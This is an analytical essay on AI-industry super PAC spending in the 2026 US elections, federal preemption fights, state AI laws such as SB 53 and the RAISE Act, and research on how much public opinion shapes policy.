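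Leading the Future kept one supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, but Lasher, who won the seat, also supported regulation, so the change in policy was small. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

Deterrence is therefore the main thing the network could have gained. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the network wanted politicians to know it would target them if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input. Public First wanted politicians to know it would support them.

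Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, doesn't seem to have been deterred. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he campaigned against the money of AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs". He won his race for the state senate in the same week that Bores lost. This is encouraging for advocates of regulation, but one example proves little, because a politician who has been deterred may never propose a bill, and nobody would hear about it.

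The primary also weakened support for Leading the Future. Afterwards, OpenAI employees objected strongly to Brockman's involvement, and he dropped a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the group had named, distanced himself in October. Bores said that the spending had made AI a more prominent issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

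### The retreat to safe seats

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but were more cautious afterwards. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, while its network still reported $34 million in cash. Its general election spending eventually reached about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

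Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen thinks the companies underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. That probably explains part of the retreat, but companies also have ordinary reasons to spend early. In a safe seat, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and fewer people vote in it than in the general election, so an advertising campaign can have more effect.

Leading the Future's allies made one large exception in the last weeks of the campaign, when Building the Future supported Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. The network's super PACs spent $4.8 million on the race, or about $4.1 million by Bloomberg's count. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

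*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports Carson's conclusion that "being pro-data center can't help you". The race is a poor test of whether the industry's help hurts a candidate, because the super PAC stepped in when Graham already looked likely to lose. Still, nearly $5 million was not enough to save her. Andrews had also campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, so even voters who liked her technology policies may not have been thinking about AI companies.

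Public First helped two better-known candidates win House seats: Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. A Democrat was going to win Wiener's San Francisco district anyway. Rutinel's victory is more informative because he unseated a Republican, Gabe Evans, and made his record on AI central to his campaign. Public First spent about $600,000 against Evans, and Larsen's super PAC had spent $977,000 on Rutinel in the primary.

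Both men had done what Leading the Future attacked Bores for doing, and it did not end their political careers. Other legislators can now cite them if a colleague warns that an AI bill would be career-ending.

### Why win rates mislead

By Bloomberg's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won (85 per cent), compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59 per cent). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time, including a close Senate contest in Mississippi, but their results can't change the comparison much.

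Leading the Future's higher win rate does not show that it was better at winning elections, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Quite a few also had little record on AI. If campaign money had no effect, a group that backed 40 candidates with a 98 per cent chance of winning each and eight with an even chance should expect about 43 wins out of 48. A group that backed five near-certain winners and 12 candidates with even chances should expect about 11 wins out of 17. These mixtures are invented, but the expected results are close to the two networks' actual records.

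Backing a certain winner can still be useful, because it may earn goodwill from someone who will vote on AI laws and lets a group advertise a high success rate. White (2026) points out in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that 32 of the 39 candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, a group linked to the company Coinbase, already had at least a 75 per cent chance of winning.

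White therefore looked at competitive races separately. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve, and the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of them. Her chart shows $74 million of $92.4 million going to losing campaigns, but her text gives $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, for a total of $103 million.

The gap between the two totals probably comes from primary money. The $92.4 million matches the general election money that White's *Election results* lists for races rated as toss-ups or leaning toward one party. Several entries in the article also include money from primaries. By either total, most of the money went to candidates who lost.

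But most of that money had nothing to do with AI. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to stop one Democrat, Sherrod Brown, from winning a Senate seat in Ohio. The AI money in White's twelve races looks like this:

| Race | AI money | For or against | Outcome for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future network, $4.1 million | For Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
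| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million | For Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | For Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | For Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | For Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 | For Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
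| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Against Laurie Buckhout (R) | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | You Can Push Back, $977,000 in the primary | For Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | For Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

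The outcome column refers to the general election. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned against politicians who would regulate it.

In the nine races that White counts as losses, AI groups spent about $7 million, more than half of it in South Carolina. That is less than a tenth of the $74.7 million. White's tally is strong evidence that crypto groups did badly in Ohio, but it doesn't show that AI money generally loses elections.

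In the table, however, AI groups that supported Republicans almost always lost, and those that opposed Republicans won. Public First, which wanted stricter rules, lost in Alabama, just as groups that wanted looser rules lost elsewhere.

### A revolt against AI or a Democratic wave

Several people interpreted the results as a revolt against the AI industry. Bores told Miller and colleagues that siding with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Shaunna Thomas, who founded Guardrails Alliance, said "the story could not be clearer". Bores, Thomas and Carson all have an interest in that reading. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, has less reason to exaggerate the backlash. She thought AI and data centres had certainly been a factor, and that her party's talk of beating China had put voters off.

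Some election results support this. Brown won in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas, after both campaigned on voters' worries about data centres. Several Democrats who did the same in House races in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin also won.

But Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats that year as voters punished Trump's party over the economy, the cost of living and the war with Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). So Democrats who talked about data centres would probably have won many of the same races if they had talked about something else.

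In Fortune's tally of the closest races, as Stan reports, most Republicans backed by either network lost. This suggests that voters weren't mainly punishing opposition to AI rules, since Public First's Republicans should then have done better than Leading the Future's. Many voters may not have known which network backed which candidate, because the advertisements so often left AI out, but in that case they weren't voting on the networks' dispute either.

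To estimate AI's effect, analysts could compare Democrats who campaigned on it with Democrats in similar districts who didn't. If the first group's vote share had risen by nine points since the last election and the second group's by eight, AI might explain the extra point, which could decide a close race but not the overall result. The accounts that describe a revolt don't include such a comparison. In the exit poll, data centres ranked well behind corruption and the cost of living, which suggests that AI helped Democrats in some places but didn't cause the wave.

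The results could still change policy if politicians believe the voter revolt over AI is real. Representative Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, called them an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue much more than the industry's money. That fear could deter them from siding with the industry even if voters had actually been angry about something else, such as grocery prices.

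### Public mobilisation or concentrated power

Campaign Legal Center treats the rival networks as parts of the same problem. It counts more than $180 million from AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from a small group of executives and investors. It argues that when people who profit from an industry pay to shape its rules, they drown out everyone else. The centre wants stronger disclosure rules, stricter enforcement of the ban on coordination with candidates and, eventually, an end to unlimited election spending.

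Anthropic argues that staying out would have left the opponents of regulation unopposed. When it announced its first $20 million in February, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, and that "vast resources" had already gone to groups on the other side. Public First can add that most Americans want more regulation. Leading the Future argues that its agenda is good for the country because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and help China. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that people serious about passing safety rules should build a broad coalition.

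Anthropic's argument reasonably justifies giving money, but the spending is not public mobilisation. Public First's policies may be popular, but a few donors and strategists decide which candidates to help. In North Carolina, a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam, in the primary. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, which made her a sensible choice for the network, but people worried about AI had not necessarily asked for her. Stricter rules could also benefit Anthropic commercially, as critics of Amodei's plan to slow down have argued.

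The contest had some public benefits. Competing donors are probably less dangerous than donors who all want the same thing, and voters learned from the New York fight that AI companies were trying to influence who represented them. The OpenAI employees who objected to Brockman's donations also acted politically without a super PAC, and he gave less money afterwards. Guardrails Alliance may turn out to be a real membership movement. How many members and small donors it has would be better evidence of that than how many of its candidates win.

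Elon Musk, who controls xAI, gave $486 million to help Republicans, more than four times what the two networks spent together. He had many reasons besides AI, but people who warn about power concentration worry about what AI fortunes can buy, whatever the donor's motive. Musk's money bought very little this time. Only two of the 40 candidates he supported with at least $100,000 won, and James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race in Texas, used Musk's spending as a line of attack. But the election was a wave against the party Musk backed, and his money might achieve more in a closer year.

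Funding a winning candidate doesn't guarantee their support on AI policy either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds as governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat praised for fighting MAGA, called for federal guardrails after his win and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

The industry may not need many loyal allies to stop a bill, because most legislation needs 60 of 100 Senate votes. Hunt made the same point about AI regulation after the election. But the national standard that Leading the Future wants would also need 60 votes, and neither network came close to electing 60 senators who share its position.

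## Which laws changed, and what part public pressure played

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws, and the longest fight over AI in Washington was about whether to allow such state laws. Governors, parents, podcasters and their listeners visibly pressured politicians, but it is harder to show that this pressure changed how any law turned out.

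### How to tell whether pressure worked

Nobody can rerun a vote without the phone calls, so evidence that the calls changed the result is always indirect. The evidence is stronger if politicians changed position soon after hearing from the public and nothing else in between could explain the change. It is stronger still if those who heard a lot changed more often than those who heard little. Suppose 20 senators are undecided about a bill. Ten of them get 1,000 calls each and seven vote no, while the other ten get hardly any calls and three vote no. The calls may then explain about four of the seven no votes in the first group, unless callers had picked the senators who were already wavering.

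Changes to a bill's text can also be evidence of public pressure, for example when a sponsor adds an exemption for whatever people are complaining about. An admission from the losing side that pressure worked is stronger evidence than the winning campaigners' own claims, because campaigners raise money on their victories. A law that politicians backed in defiance of their party leaders or a powerful industry is also better evidence than one nearly everyone wanted anyway.

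Evidence is strong if it has several of these signs and there is no good rival explanation. It is moderate if a rival explanation is nearly as good, and weak if it shows only that the public liked the result.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In 2024 the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed that Congress bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas suggested the idea at a hearing in May 2025, and House Republicans put it into Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

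Senate Republicans could pass a budget bill without Democratic votes, but only if everything in it concerned the budget. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition for federal grants, so that states would lose money for broadband or AI infrastructure if they regulated AI. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Opponents warned that states would risk their share of $42 billion in broadband funds as well as the $500 million set aside for AI.

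Opposition was unusually broad. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led a group of 17 Republican governors. Attorneys general from 40 states objected (37 by another count), as did organisations from the Heritage Foundation on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes a letter from Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, who wrote that the ban would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

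On the last weekend of June, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's most outspoken Republican critic. The deal cut the ban to five years and was meant to spare some state laws, including those on child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. On Monday morning the Republicans seemed to have enough votes for it.

Nguyen describes the next 24 hours in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, told the podcaster Steve Bannon that the compromise was worse than the original. The two spent hours on Bannon's show, War Room, urging listeners to call their senators. Bannon also phoned Blackburn to promise his audience's support, while Davis asked Trump's team to keep the president out of it. That evening Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and she and the Democrat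 Maria Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment after four in the morning on 1 July.

Removing the ban required fewer Republican defectors than the margin suggests. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four were enough if every Democrat opposed the ban. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul were already against it, and Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine brought the number to four. After that, the other Republicans had little reason to defend a provision that was going to lose, and Trump never told them to. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Explaining the result therefore means explaining why Blackburn and Collins turned against the ban.

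The governors' letter can't have been enough by itself, because it arrived before the weekend and the ban still seemed likely to pass on Monday. It may have made the ban easier to abandon, since Republican senators who voted against it could claim to be siding with Republican governors. The influence of child-safety groups is clearer. Cruz is unlikely to have offered to exempt child-safety laws unless he thought he needed to, and Blackburn rejected the deal partly because she thought it could still let technology companies exploit children.

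There is less evidence that the phone calls had an effect. Davis says that 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times, an average of 90 contacts per senator, or about 170 if they all went to Republicans. That is a modest number, and nobody has published a count for each senator, so we can't compare senators who received many contacts with those who received few. Blackburn's office denies that Bannon persuaded her. She also had other reasons to oppose the ban. On 18 June she had joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of their two states at an event against it. The music industry matters a great deal in Tennessee, and five weeks after the vote she announced that she was running for governor there.

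Still, the losing side attributed the defeat to outside opposition. Cruz said his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it, and he blamed "outside interests". Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists, who had been trying to count votes all day, credited Bannon and Davis. There is strong evidence that organised opposition defeated the ban, but moderate evidence at best that calls from the public did, because Bannon and Davis were also privately calling senators' offices and the White House then.

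The campaign against the ban also warned about concentrated power. Davis told listeners it was an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*. Bannon said afterwards that he opposed unregulated AI "driven by four people", meaning Altman, Musk, Amodei and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Extinction hardly came up. A commentator quoted in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a LessWrong forum post, was glad that the ban had failed but noticed that almost nobody had mentioned catastrophic risk aloud. Nobody can tell how much the talk of monopolists added, since listeners also heard warnings about children, copyright and censorship.

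### The defence bill and Trump's order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Attorneys general objected once more, as did more than 290 state lawmakers. On 2 December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. In ARI's *AI law preemption dropped from NDAA*, Brad Carson, who leads Public First and is president of the advocacy group ARI, credited a movement of parents, workers, faith leaders and voters with getting it dropped. But Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) mentions resistance from members of the defence committees, who had their own reasons to keep an unrelated dispute out of their bill.

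At least one lawmaker cited public opinion. In a letter opposing both the measure and a planned executive order, Matsui (2025), a Democratic representative from California, cited a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. But the survey question didn't distinguish state rules from federal ones, and as a Californian Democrat she would probably have opposed the measure whatever the polls said. The evidence that public pressure decided this round is weak to moderate.

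Nine days after Scalise's remark, Trump acted without Congress by issuing an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed officials to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits, withheld funding and states' fear of both.

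Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override state laws but exempt child safety, most rules about data centres and the states' own use of AI. The exemption for children suggests that the summer's campaign influenced the White House. But it applies only to the proposed bill, and the task force may still sue over any state AI law.

Two states then retreated before any court had ruled. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which was meant to prevent discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Polis had doubted the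 original law since he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have hastened the change.

In Utah, Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill cleared a House committee with no votes against it. The White House then wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The evidence of pressure is better here than for most of the public campaigns, because the target, the demand and the date are all known, but this pressure came from the president's staff, not the public. Fiefia told a panel in December that he would bring the bill back.

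### Preemption after the midterms

Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws have become more favourable to the states. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers wrote to oppose the override. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applied only to developers of very large models and barred states from imposing new duties on them to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents.

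On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a version with what she calls floor preemption, under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. Fiefia's bill, for example, would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. If a federal law allowed 30 days, an ordinary preemption clause would cancel a state rule like that. Floor preemption would keep it and cancel only weaker state rules, such as one that allowed 60 days.

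Trahan made this change 16 days after her party won both chambers, and the obvious explanation is that she no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the change and that Trahan may go ahead without him. So there is moderate evidence that the election changed the bill, but it is less clear whether voters' opinions about AI did. Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, because more than half of exit poll respondents said the issue had weighed heavily in their choice. But more respondents called corruption or the cost of living crucial, and the poll can't show which issue won the Democrats their majority.

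It would still be hard to pass. Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and at least 259 representatives. To override a veto with everyone present, they would need 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives. *AI After The Midterms* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, points out that Trump's order and the Justice Department's task force remain in place.

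The technology industry still wants one national standard. Its complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some basis, since states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the trade group CCIA. The group's claim that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 has a much weaker basis, because it relies on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A federal floor would not give the industry a single standard, because companies would still have to follow every stricter state law.

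Preemption matters for power concentration whatever its supporters intend. If states could not regulate AI, a company or president would have one government to win over or take control of, instead of 51.

### How the state laws took shape

California's first attempt at a law on frontier AI failed in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill by Scott Wiener, then a state senator. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. Newsom objected that the bill based its strict standards on a model's size without considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

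Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and they must not punish employees who report serious risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September.

A similar change took place within a single bill, New York's RAISE Act. One software trade association urged legislators to withdraw it, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both companies also backed Illinois' SB 315 in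 2026, so by then their support no longer depended on a law being weak.

There is moderate to strong evidence that industry pressure changed the terms of these laws, because the new terms met the industry's objections and the governors dealt with those objections openly. The evidence that the public caused the laws is weak. Polls showed majorities in favour of regulation, but no large campaign demanded SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and both began with legislators who cared about the subject. Public support may still have mattered by making it awkward for a governor to sign nothing.

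In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may audit AI systems for compliance with California law. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, a more select group that the state will designate. Neither law requires a company to have an audit, although having one may reduce its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance opposed them because they would add a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

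Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the reports on the Hugging Face attack, which came shortly before Newsom signed the bills on 9 September. His next step reflected that month's alarm more clearly. On 18 September he ordered his officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year, and to consider placing auditors inside frontier developers and requiring a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Amodei had proposed evaluators inside companies six days earlier. Newsom may have been responding to him, to the news or to worried voters, but nothing published so far shows which.

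There is stronger evidence that labour unions influenced Newsom. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The state's chamber of commerce led the opposition. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2025, but he signed this one on the last possible day, 30 September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. His reversal despite continued business opposition is moderate evidence that he responded to pressure, though differences between the two bills may also have persuaded him. The federation has members, money and a permanent presence in Sacramento, which few groups worried about AI and power can match.

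### The White House accord

Pressure had less effect on the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that more than 60 of Trump's conservative allies, including Bannon, sent him a letter on 18 May 2026 asking him to have AI models vetted before release. His staff were already preparing an executive order on AI because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Three days after the letter, Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, phoned Trump to object to the order, and Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Trump did not sign it, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). In June he issued an order for a voluntary framework instead.

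Bannon, who had been on the winning side in July 2025, lost in May. In July his allies only needed to block a measure in the Senate, which a handful of senators could do. In May they needed one man to act, and people with more to offer him could reach him by phone. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that outside pressure works better when many people share a decision and the aim is to block something.

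Trump signed the accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, after the summer's break-ins and five weeks before the midterms. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Gizmodo reported that he later chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

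Public alarm is one plausible cause of the accord. Trump had rejected new guardrails two weeks earlier, and his party was about to face voters who disliked data centres and wanted more regulation. Another is that the companies preferred a promise to the laws that members of Congress were proposing. Amodei and Altman had also already committed their companies to outside evaluators, so the accord partly restated what they had offered. The evidence that public pressure caused the accord is weak. Its terms don't show which explanation is right, because a president worried about voters and an industry trying to avoid legislation could both have wanted them.

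The accord is flawed as a check on power because it is a bargain between the president and the companies, two of the parties that could misuse AI. If a president and a developer agreed to use a model against the president's opponents, neither would have a reason to enforce the accord, and nobody else would have the right to.

### What the new rules protect against

Most of these provisions address accidents, attacks, harm to children or privacy. Only a few bear directly on who holds power.

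| Provision | Status in December 2026 | Main risk addressed | Use against concentrated power or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and incident reports | Law in California and New York | Catastrophic accidents and attacks | Slight; outsiders learn more about developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Law in California | Catastrophic accidents and attacks | Real, but limited by the definition of a danger |
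| Independent auditors | Law in California; audits optional | Breaches of state law | Large if audits covered hidden loyalties |
| Limits on automated dismissal | Law in California | Misuse by employers | Direct, but only at work |
| Easier deletion of personal data | Law in California | Loss of privacy, fraud | Indirect; agencies could buy fewer records |
| Audits of chatbots used by minors | Law in California | Harm to children | Almost none |
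| Right to move data to a rival service | Law in Utah from July 2027; social media only | Dependence on large platforms | Direct, but narrow |
| Internal controls and outside auditor | White House accord; voluntary | Unsafe development | Slight; nobody can enforce it |
| Emergency orders to stop a model | Bills in Congress | Imminent catastrophe | Restrains companies but strengthens the executive |

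SB 53's protection for whistleblowers depends partly on how it defines catastrophic risk. The law defines it as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. An engineer might discover that her company has trained a model to favour its chief executive's interests when advising officials. If the model has caused no deaths or physical damage and remains under control, she might have no protection under SB 53 unless the company has also broken the law in some other way.

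Audits have a similar gap. California's auditors check compliance with state law, and none of the state laws described here bans secret loyalties, so legislators would have to add a ban before auditors could check for violations. California's strict independence rules do answer part of Karpf's complaint that evaluators would be too close to the companies. Auditors may not review their own work, have a financial interest that would compromise them, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the past 12 months.

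None of the new laws limits government surveillance. California has made data brokers check for deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45, which slightly reduces the number of records that anyone, including a federal agency, can buy. But the state can't control how the Pentagon or immigration officers use AI. Only Congress or the courts could impose the restrictions on buying personal data in bulk that Amodei proposed in June. Democrats and outside groups have said they will investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools, and the new Democratic majorities will be able to demand documents even if Trump vetoes every bill.

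Competition rules have made little progress either. Utah's data law, which Fiefia also wrote, lets people take their posts and contacts to another social network. A similar right to move data between AI agents would help with the problem von Thun describes, where users find it hard to leave an agent that knows them well. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner has proposed letting verified AI agents use the major online platforms, which could stop a platform from admitting only its own agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI's request for antitrust protection would instead weaken competition rules.

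None of these laws gives the public a stake in an AI company. SB 53 calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public source of computing power that could help researchers and start-ups that can't afford to rent it from the largest firms. Warner wants to use tax revenue linked to data centres to retrain workers and support employers. His proposal would spread some of the money from AI, but it wouldn't give anyone outside the companies a say in what they build.

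The strongest proposals are the hardest to classify because they could either prevent abuses of power or enable them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", even one it was using only internally. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain disasters. Either power could stop a company that was preparing to use AI for a power grab, if its plans counted as a catastrophe. But the president can fire both secretaries, and the government has already excluded Anthropic from defence work after a dispute over surveillance and weapons. Unless courts could review such orders quickly, a president could threaten to shut down the best model of a developer that refused to help him.

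## The arguments for and against political mobilisation

The case for mobilising citizens over AI and power rests on four premises:

1. When few voters pay attention to an issue, organised industry usually gets the rules it wants.
2. Industry loses much of that advantage once many voters care.
3. Campaigners can direct public pressure towards measures that check power.
4. The public will lose leverage as AI replaces its labour, so delay is costly.

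Someone could accept the first two premises and still oppose a campaign, because voters might use their influence to get cheaper electricity and leave control of AI as it is. The fourth premise is about timing. If it is false, campaigners lose less by waiting until they know more about the risk.

### When few voters are watching

The best-known evidence for the first premise is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a 2014 paper by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and recorded which interest groups supported or opposed the change.

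Considered alone, the views of middle-income Americans predicted policy fairly well. But when Gilens and Page put middle-income opinion, affluent opinion and the positions of interest groups into one statistical model, the estimated effect of middle-income opinion fell from 0.64 to 0.03. The estimated effect was 0.76 for affluent opinion and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and several journalists called the result proof of an oligarchy.

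That goes further than the study did. Gilens (2015) points out in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want because affluent people tend to want the same ones. He claims that ordinary citizens' own opinions don't cause the result.

The overlap also makes the two groups' influence hard to separate. Their support for the policies has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that it always rose and fell together. Bashir (2015) simulated a world in which middle-income Americans had substantial influence, and reported that the method used by Gilens and Page still estimated that influence as near zero in more than a fifth of trials. But the simulation was faulty, as it kept only about one in twenty of the datasets it generated, and middle-income opinion mattered unusually little in those. Without that filter and one other questionable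 step, the misleading result appears in less than 1 per cent of trials.

Bashir's simpler counts are more useful. When at least 80 per cent of middle-income Americans favoured a change, the government made it 47 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when at least 80 per cent of affluent Americans favoured one. When the two groups disagreed, each got its way about equally often. The full model explains less than a tenth of the variation in what the government did.

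Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticises the earlier research by Gilens that led up to the 2014 paper. To tell the income groups apart, Gilens had looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this produced Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears or reverses when a researcher combines the parts. Here is an invented example with four policies:

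| Policy | Low-income support | Affluent support | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 35% |

Affluent people support policies A and B more than low-income people do, and policies C and D less. Within each pair, the policy with more low-income support is 10 percentage points more likely to become law. But across all four policies, a straight line plotting the chance of passage against low-income support is flat, while the same line for affluent support rises. A researcher who saw only those two lines would conclude that lawmakers respond to affluent people but not to low-income people.

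The example doesn't prove that lawmakers listen to the poor either. Support among the affluent also rises within each pair, so lawmakers might be following only the affluent. Enns accepts that these data can't show which income group has more influence, but he finds that policy follows the opinions of the public as a whole, even after accounting for interest groups' positions.

In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated ...”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much, since it still seems that "rich people rule". Enns replied that many people took the original finding literally, and that if the public had no influence, there would be nothing it could do. He also thinks that telling people they have no influence may discourage them from taking part in politics and make populist candidates more attractive. Campaigners who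 say that billionaires decide everything may therefore make their own supporters less likely to act.

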